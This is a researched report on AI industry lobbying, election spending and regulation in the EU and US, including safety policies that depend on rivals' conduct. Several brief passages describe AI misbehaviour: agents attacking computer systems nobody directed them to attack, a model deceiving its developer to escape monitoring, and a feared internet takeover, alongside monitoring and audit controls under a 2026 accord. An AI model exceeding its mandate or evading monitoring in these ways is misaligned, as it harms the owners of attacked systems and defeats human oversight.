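| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Grants part of it: most developers must document their models, but only the most capable ones need risk testing |
| Reject a special tier for the most capable models | Google, October 2023 | Refuses it |
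| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta | Refuses it: developers must publish a summary of what they trained on |
| Leave text out of the labelling rules | Google and Microsoft | Refuses it: companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot |
| Drop references to independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly grants it: developers test their own models, though the Commission may appoint experts |
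| Use codes of conduct without initial sanctions | France, Germany and Italy | Mostly refuses it: the duties are binding, though fines could begin only in August 2026 |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that only GPT-4 had passed that threshold. The tier therefore left out Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

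### Was this capture?

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies had captured the process. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires a public interest that evidence can test, a shift away from that interest, and effective action by the industry. By that standard, the evidence supports only part of the Observatory's conclusion.

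The industry's intent is clear from its own papers. The evidence that it influenced France and Germany is fairly good, since Polu described that influence himself and the German position matched Aleph Alpha's. But the idea of regulating uses rather than models came from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and governments could support it without being prompted. Germany's economy ministry also had its own reasons to court the industry. An internal memo in April 2023 recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because the subject was getting so much media attention.

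It is harder to say what the law would have looked like if it had served the public. The final Act was more favourable to the industry than Parliament's text of June 2023, but less favourable than the 2021 proposal, because it gave developers new duties. Parliament's text is not a neutral yardstick either. MEPs had held 225 reported meetings about AI that year before they voted on it, most of them with industry, while civil society groups thought the text did not go far enough. The three governments' position came close to capture, but they did not get the law they wanted. If the Act itself was captured, the capture was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the public is probably better off with these rules than with none.

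### Counting influence in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns across many such episodes. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence through markets, "elusion of law", and influence on knowledge and public debate. They applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

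They found 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters stories. Influence on knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by elusion of law, which covers ignoring existing laws or stretching their meaning. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to national interest and competitiveness were also frequent.

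These counts depend on judgement. Two researchers labelled each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some mechanisms also include conduct that may be harmless. A company that publicly complains of unfair rules counts as "playing victim", and an official who repeats an industry argument may simply find it convincing.

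The method can show what influence looks like when journalists report it and which justifications tend to accompany it, but not how often influence occurs. Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, although the Reuters sample begins during the AI Act's final negotiations, when companies were lobbying intensively. Much of that lobbying came to light through document requests, and a wire service reports mostly what happens in public. The researchers also selected stories about regulation, so finding a mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles is little evidence of how common influence is.

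The method also cannot show how much any law changed, and Birhane and colleagues say their results do not address the effect on regulatory outcomes. Their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency must therefore rest on other evidence, such as the comparison of requests with legal texts.

### The code of practice

The Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Birhane and colleagues complain that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional.

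The final code appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

Companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code, which gives them power over it that they lack over a statute. The Commission needed the largest developers to sign, or the code would have guided none of the companies that mattered, so every objection they raised during the drafting carried an implicit threat to stay out. Meta's refusal to sign shows that the drafters did not give in to every such threat.

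### The delay

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed the "Digital Omnibus", which would delay the high-risk rules and link their start to the availability of technical standards.

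Parliament and the Council replaced that link with fixed dates. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
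| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | none | December 2026 |

The delay gave companies 16 more months to comply with one group of rules and 12 more for another, but no extra time for the rules on general-purpose models. It may also exempt some systems permanently, because the Act generally does not cover high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A firm that starts selling software for ranking job applicants in 2027 may therefore never have to meet the new duties for that version, and rejected applicants would not get the protection those duties were meant to provide.

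Officials said the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act, and without one they have to interpret phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy themselves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first standard only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

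This explanation fits which rules were delayed better than lobbying by the largest AI companies does. The Omnibus did not postpone the general-purpose rules, which those companies cared about most. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But missing standards explain only why officials had a problem, not why they chose to solve it with a delay. The Act already allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if standards were late. Once Parliament and the Council had fixed the dates, companies could wait until December 2027 even if every standard appeared in January.

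Worry about competitiveness helps to explain the choice. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology firms. By October 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was openly calling for deregulation, as Birhane and colleagues point out. The digital industry's lobbying spending also rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). These figures cover lobbying on every digital law, so they do not show how much was spent on the AI Act.

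The cost to small firms is a weaker argument for delay, because a delay only postpones that cost. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, notes that the Omnibus also simplified duties for smaller organisations, which addresses the problem directly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes a similar complaint from the other side of the debate. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gained time without fixing this.

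These reasons plausibly worked together. The missing standards gave officials a respectable justification for a delay, and companies and governments worried about growth had already persuaded many of them that a delay would be welcome. The public evidence does not show whether the delay would have been shorter without the lobbying.

### Who writes the standards?

The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, European bodies whose committees include many people from the companies that will have to follow them. This makes sense because engineers who build AI systems know which tests work. But the committees decide what the Act's general phrases require in practice, and they work largely out of public view.

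An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 how large companies dominate such committees. Taking part takes hours of work every week, which most campaign groups cannot spare. Consultants can join without naming their clients, so a company might have one employee and six or seven consultants on a committee. The participant concluded that "you pay to buy the votes". One anonymous account does not show how common this is, but the rule that lets consultants hide their clients would make it hard to find out.

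The slow progress on the standards is better evidence of a bad timetable than of companies trying to delay the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and set a deadline only nine months after publication. The committees had to begin work on requirements that the negotiators were still changing. A company that controlled a committee would also have reason to finish quickly, because a lenient standard would give it the legal presumption that it complied.

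### Asking, carrying the request and agreeing to it

Sending officials a position paper is not wrong, even if it runs to 134 pages. Legislators need to know whether a duty is workable, and they can reject bad advice, as the table of requests shows they often did. Companies deserve criticism when they conceal information officials need to judge the advice.

Mistral may have done this. It told the French government that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American technology. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft at the same time, and Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in February 2024. Some Green MEPs asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing does not show that, because Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules.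 Nor does the partnership refute Mistral's argument, since a small developer may need a large company's computers. But if Mistral kept the talks from French officials, it withheld a fact directly relevant to their decision, and if it told them, the officials repeated an argument they had reason to doubt.

The three governments bear more responsibility than the start-ups, because they had votes to cast on behalf of the public. Supporting a domestic industry is a legitimate aim, but they could have pursued it by seeking an exemption for small developers, who could still have signed the code voluntarily to win customers' trust. Instead, they tried to remove binding duties from every developer, including Google and OpenAI.

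Parliament's negotiators have a good excuse for their compromises, because elections were due in June 2024 and the Act might have failed without a deal. Commission officials have a weaker excuse for the imbalance in their meetings. Companies asked to see them, but the officials decided whom to meet and could have invited more researchers and civil society groups. The Commission also set the timetable for the standards, so it shares the blame for the delay whatever the lobbyists did.

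Most of the standards are unfinished, so better rules for the committees could still make a difference. Those rules could require consultants to name their clients. The EU could also pay independent experts for their time on the committees, as companies already do for their staff.

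## US election money and state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Companies that lobbied over the EU's AI Act had to persuade officials who were already in office. In the United States, companies and rich individuals can also spend unlimited sums to influence who gets elected. They usually do this through a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates. Before the November 2026 elections, AI investors and executives funded two rival networks of super PACs, one that wanted Congress to override state AI laws and one that wanted stricter rules.

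### What the states passed

In 2024 California's Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess each model's risks, add safeguards and submit to outside audits before release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency to oversee developers. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

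A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, report to the state on catastrophic risks every three months, and disclose serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The publicity matters more than the fine, because everyone can see when a company breaks the law by ignoring its own published framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

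### Attempts to override the states

Preemption occurs when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The AI industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The worry is reasonable for AI in general, since states regulate everything from hiring software to chatbots for children. It is weaker for the most advanced models, because the laws in California and New York are similar, and a company that complies with one has done most of what the other requires.

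Preemption can also be good or bad for the public, depending on what replaces the state laws. The proposals since 2025 differ widely on this.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in the House's budget bill | Bars states from enforcing most of them for ten years |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order | Threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds |
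| June 2026 | House draft, the Great American AI Act | Overrides state laws for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Overrides fewer state laws than the June draft |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overrides state laws but creates federal duties |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Leave stronger state laws in force |

The 2025 clause would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A president cannot override state laws by executive order, so Trump's order that December threatened states with federal lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Two Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy.

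The 2026 drafts offered more in return for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft, which proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft was weaker than the state laws in at least one respect, because its definition of a safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

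The sponsors then spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The resulting FRONTIER Act required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte still praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". The Senate draft went further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and Washington the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power could protect people better than California's disclosure rules do, so someone could support the draft in good faith, including its preemption.

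None of this became law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups, urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards and to let states go further.

By December, Congress had three bills of this kind before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models tested and block dangerous ones.

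- The **FRONTIER Act**, as revised by Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act**, by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

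The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November, two weeks after the election.

### Two networks and their donors

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave at least as much. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises the network's case as the belief that AI will bring abundance, while regulation entrenches established companies and helps China.

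Its method came from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry built a very large fund, spent it against candidates who favoured rules it disliked, and helped friendly candidates in both parties.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future and supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition restricts how the nonprofit can use the gift, but it cannot fully separate the gift from the elections. If the nonprofit had planned to pay for policy education from its general funds, the gift would free those funds for other uses. This is true of restricted gifts in general and does not show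 that the nonprofit used this one that way.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. An arm of Leading the Future praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", the movement around Trump. In Texas, another ad called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Both examples come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Neither slogan mentions AI, so voters could not learn from them what the donors wanted. The campaign for Proposition 22 was more open about this, because everyone could see that Uber and Lyft were asking for a law about themselves.

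### Why the totals differ

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) has the largest precise total because it counts gifts and includes groups that do not disclose their donors. Most other totals count spending, usually only in races for Congress. But the super PACs were also trying to influence state races, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

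| Source | Up to | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth | mid-August 2026 | $107 million and $55.5 million | Money that AI-focused committees raised, and what they spent on federal races |
| Campaign Legal Center | late September | over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including to undisclosed-donor groups |
| Sledge | late October | $50.7 million | What the two networks spent on primaries |
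| Stan | 5 November | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Gage | 6 November | $72.3 million | Spending reported to the federal election regulator as independent support for or opposition to candidates |

Gage's total divides into $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The side that wanted fewer rules reported spending less on candidates, despite its wealthy donors. But Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so it seems to have used far more than $27.9 million. A count of federal spending on candidates leaves out staff, research, general advertising and state races. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading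 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting.

### The Bores primary and the November results

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, two-fifths of the two networks' spending on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

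The defeat of Bores, an author of a state AI law, looks like a warning to any legislator considering an AI bill. It is harder to say that the money beat him, since his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents, and Lasher, the winner, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the seat still went to someone who wanted AI regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

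After the primary, the industry's side became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

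Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that the groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and were on course for as many as 261 House seats, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Most Republicans whom either network of AI super PACs backed in the closest races lost, though in such a year they might have lost whatever the super PACs did.

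Hashim thinks that AI did not decide most votes for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that 56 percent of voters in one poll called AI and data centres (the large buildings that house AI computers) a crucial or major factor, but more cited issues such as corruption and the cost of living. The effect was much clearer in local ballot measures on data centres, where voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 cases. This fits the theory from the 1930s truck limits, in which diffuse groups lose mainly because each member has little at stake and knows little about the rule. People living next to a data centre have a lot at stake and can easily notice it, whereas few people follow a clause on preemption.

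In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That is a fair description of the elections, but the spending could still have been a good investment. If a weaker law were worth $5 billion to the donors, spending $100 million would pay off if it made that law more than 2 percentage points more likely. Similarly, in the energy industry, a small effect on a valuable policy can justify the cost of lobbying. Altman's remark also leaves open whether the spending would have been right if it had worked.

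### Corruption without a bribe

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, gave a reason to worry about such spending even when nobody is dishonest. In *Republic, Lost* (2011), he called the problem dependence corruption. The framers of the US Constitution intended the House of Representatives to depend on "the people alone", but members of Congress now also depend on those who fund their campaigns. Lessig estimated that members spend between 30 and 70 percent of their time raising money.

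Members who spend that much time with donors learn what pleases them and gradually stop proposing things that would make the next call awkward, even if they never sell a vote. Lessig quoted Leslie Byrne, a former congresswoman, who said a colleague had advised her to "always lean to the green", meaning money. Each member may be honest, but the institution has come to depend on the wrong people.

Lessig has also compared super PACs to a protection racket. A member who fears hostile ads wants a friendly super PAC in reserve, and that super PAC will care how the member votes. A network can therefore influence members on whom it spends nothing. If this is right, the $8.1 million spent against Bores may have had its greatest effect on legislators who saw it and kept quiet, which election results would not show. With its $15 million, Public First signalled the opposite, that legislators who write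 AI safety laws will have wealthy backers. On Lessig's account this does not solve the problem, because members would then depend on two sets of donors.

The election-law scholar Richard Hasen objected that dependence corruption is really a complaint about inequality, since nobody would mind politicians depending on donors if every citizen gave the same amount. He has a point, but dependence can be a problem even when donors and voters want the same things, because a legislator who spends most of the week calling donors has less time for everyone else. Whether the problem is called corruption or inequality matters in practice because the Supreme Court allows Congress to limit political money to prevent corruption but not to make citizens' influence more equal.

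### What money buys

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested one part of Lessig's theory in a field experiment published in 2016. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in their districts. All these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation chose at random which offices to tell. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Since only this information varied, the difference cannot come from donors being better connected or more persuasive.

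The experiment measured who got meetings, not what happened afterwards. The evidence that contributions affect votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that three-quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect of contributions on legislators' votes or an effect in the wrong direction. These findings are compatible because a bill's contents are mostly fixed by the time of a vote, and a donor who has discussed a draft with a chief of staff may have had an effect that a study of votes would miss. Seeking this kind of influence would also explain why Leading the Future spent money in safe seats, where spending is unlikely to change who wins but may earn the winner's goodwill. A less suspicious explanation is that the network wanted to report victories.

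In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the results with the preferences of middle-income Americans, Americans richer than 90 percent of the population, and organised interest groups. The government made about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of the rich supported and about 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported. After accounting for the rich and the interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on whether the government made a change.

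Critics questioned how much this showed. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the middle and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of these questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method could underrate the middle's influence, partly because the two groups' preferences are so similar. Gilens and Page could reply that getting one's way because richer people agree is luck, not influence. That is a good reply about democracy, but the criticisms still remove most of the support for the popular reading that ordinary Americans usually lose.

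The study also offers little evidence about super PACs. Someone richer than nine in ten Americans is typically a successful professional who could not give anything close to $25 million. The data also do not show whether donations, education or personal contacts produced the result.

Preemption does not fit a simple story of money buying law either. Leading the Future wanted a national law that overrode the states, but by December the leading bills left stronger state laws alone. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Congressional inaction helped the truckers in 1971 but did not help the network, because the state AI laws remain in force until Congress overrides them. Congress may still override them, and members who say little in public may be more open to this than the published bills suggest.

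### Influence that needs no donation

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts early in 2024, before either network existed. The experts worked in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

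Agenda-setting, or shaping what officials discuss and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence through universities came up in ten, control of information in nine, and the status of industry figures and influence through the media in seven each. Donations and gifts were named as important at the time in only four. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because, like the military, they have the statistics, so an outsider who argues on those terms is "just losing". An expert at an EU think tank said that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

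Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, and only three discussed companies using rules to keep out competitors. Because the researchers interviewed so few people and chose them partly for convenience, the counts show which channels knowledgeable people noticed but not how much each one affected policy. Donations would surely rank higher if Wei and colleagues repeated the interviews after 2026.

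The idea that companies overwhelm officials with information can be tested directly. Federal agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and publish them. In November 2026 Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They left out comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, then used language models to find every source that each comment cited. Longer comments cite more, so the researchers held length constant when they compared groups. Their estimates imply these figures for a comment of typical length:

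| Who commented | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and they did not cite their own work reliably more often than other groups did. Trade associations, which represent many of the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so some firms may leave the legal arguments to their associations.

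Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that the industry captures regulators through information. Counting citations is an imperfect way to measure evidence, because a company can describe its own system accurately without citing anything, and a bad argument can have a long list of references. But the finding undercuts companies that demand "evidence-based" regulation and then supply less evidence than their critics. The finding is also a reason to look at other channels, since Tran and colleagues point out that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Earlier research on federal rules found that business comments have a disproportionate influence on the final text. If that also holds for AI, the influence comes from something other than the number of sources.

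### Paying for rules that bind the donor

The railways, outsourcing firms and ride companies in the earlier cases paid for rules that favoured them, but Anthropic has given money to promote rules that it would have to obey. One can admire this or see it as a more sophisticated way of seeking an advantage.

The charge of self-interest starts from unequal costs. Suppose a law makes every large developer spend $50 million a year on safety tests, when one company already spends $40 million and its rival spends nothing.

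| | Spending before the law | Spending after it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that already tests | $40 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Rival that does not | 0 | $50 million | $50 million |

The critic says that the first company has paid $10 million to impose $50 million on its rival. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. The first company can reply that testing left it $40 million a year worse off than its rival, and that the law merely ends a penalty for being careful. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, so knowing who gains is not enough to establish the company's motive.

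A more useful question is whether the company supports rules that demand more than it already does and that give decisions to someone it does not control. SB 53 is a weak test of Anthropic, which had published its own safety policy in 2023, two years before California required one. Supporting the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be a stronger test for any company, because their findings could embarrass it. Even a sincere company may be biased about which tests are good, just as Apple may have overrated the security benefits of rules that earned it money.

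Leading the Future argues that regulation protects established companies from new ones. This is a weak objection to SB 53, because its main duties do not apply to start-ups with revenue below $500 million. It is a stronger objection to the MONITOR Act, since needing a licence for each release would be a greater burden for a small developer. But Brockman helps to run OpenAI, one of the largest established companies, so if strict rules protected such companies, he would be spending money to remove his own company's advantage. He may believe that the rules would harm everyone, or he may expect them to harm OpenAI more than any protection would help it.

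The two kinds of spending still differ morally in who bears the risk. If a company defeats a needed safety rule, the harm may fall on outsiders who did not agree to it, whereas a company that wins such a rule bears at least some of the burden itself. That makes money for stricter rules easier to defend, provided that the rules work. But bad rules also hurt outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a medicine that AI could have helped to find, so a donor who wants to be regulated still has to show that the rule is good.

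The Campaign Legal Center criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for their method, which it says drowns out ordinary citizens, and wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Lessig's theory leads to the same conclusion. A member of Congress who thinks she owes her seat to Public First may listen more closely to Anthropic when deciding what a safety test should include, even if most voters agree with her about having tests. Amodei's $1 million creates less of this dependence than a gift of $25 million would, and Anthropic's ban on using its larger gift for elections reduces it further, but neither removes it.

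Public First can answer that Leading the Future moved first and that staying out would have left it unopposed. That is a good excuse for joining in, but it would not excuse either network for opposing a spending limit that applied to both. Neither network made the rules of election spending, which follow largely from the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, but donors on this scale can help to change them. A donor who says the money is purely defensive should be willing to publicly support a limit on both networks.

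Schiff has welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he argues that Congress should require independent monitors for all companies. Such a law would bind donors and non-donors equally, which voluntary promises like those in the White House Accord of September 2026 cannot do. It would also prevent companies that had funded the political argument from deciding for themselves whether to have monitors.

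Candidates bear limited responsibility for a super PAC's support, because the law forbids them to coordinate with it and they cannot stop its ads. But they can disown an ad and state their position on preemption before anyone spends money on the question. Members who privately favour a safety rule but drop it for fear of attack ads are to blame for that choice, as Gerald Ford was for protecting his members from the truckers, although the donors who made them afraid share the blame.

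## The race between AI companies: players who ask for rules

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies began to ask for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, responded favourably. But Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and most of his plan depended on other companies or governments joining in.

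### The claim that nobody can slow down alone

Amodei blames "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He also writes that a company that declines to build the technology may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump has used the national version of this argument to oppose regulation. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on advanced models because he disliked the text, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody". The version he signed in June relied on voluntary collaboration, according to Fortune (2026).

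The companies' safety policies also take rivals into account. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the 2024 version, it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the commitment made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

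OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed and to announce the decision. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and two of its executives pointed to "global competition" for leadership in AI.

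If every company keeps its safeguards only while its rivals do, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. Still, publishing such a condition is more honest than making an absolute promise and breaking it. A company could also promise to hold back whenever its main rivals verifiably do the same. It would give up nothing if they refused, so a company that mentions its rivals only when it lowers its standards is applying the argument in one direction.

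### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- Controls monitor each model during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
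- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An outside auditor checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

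| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

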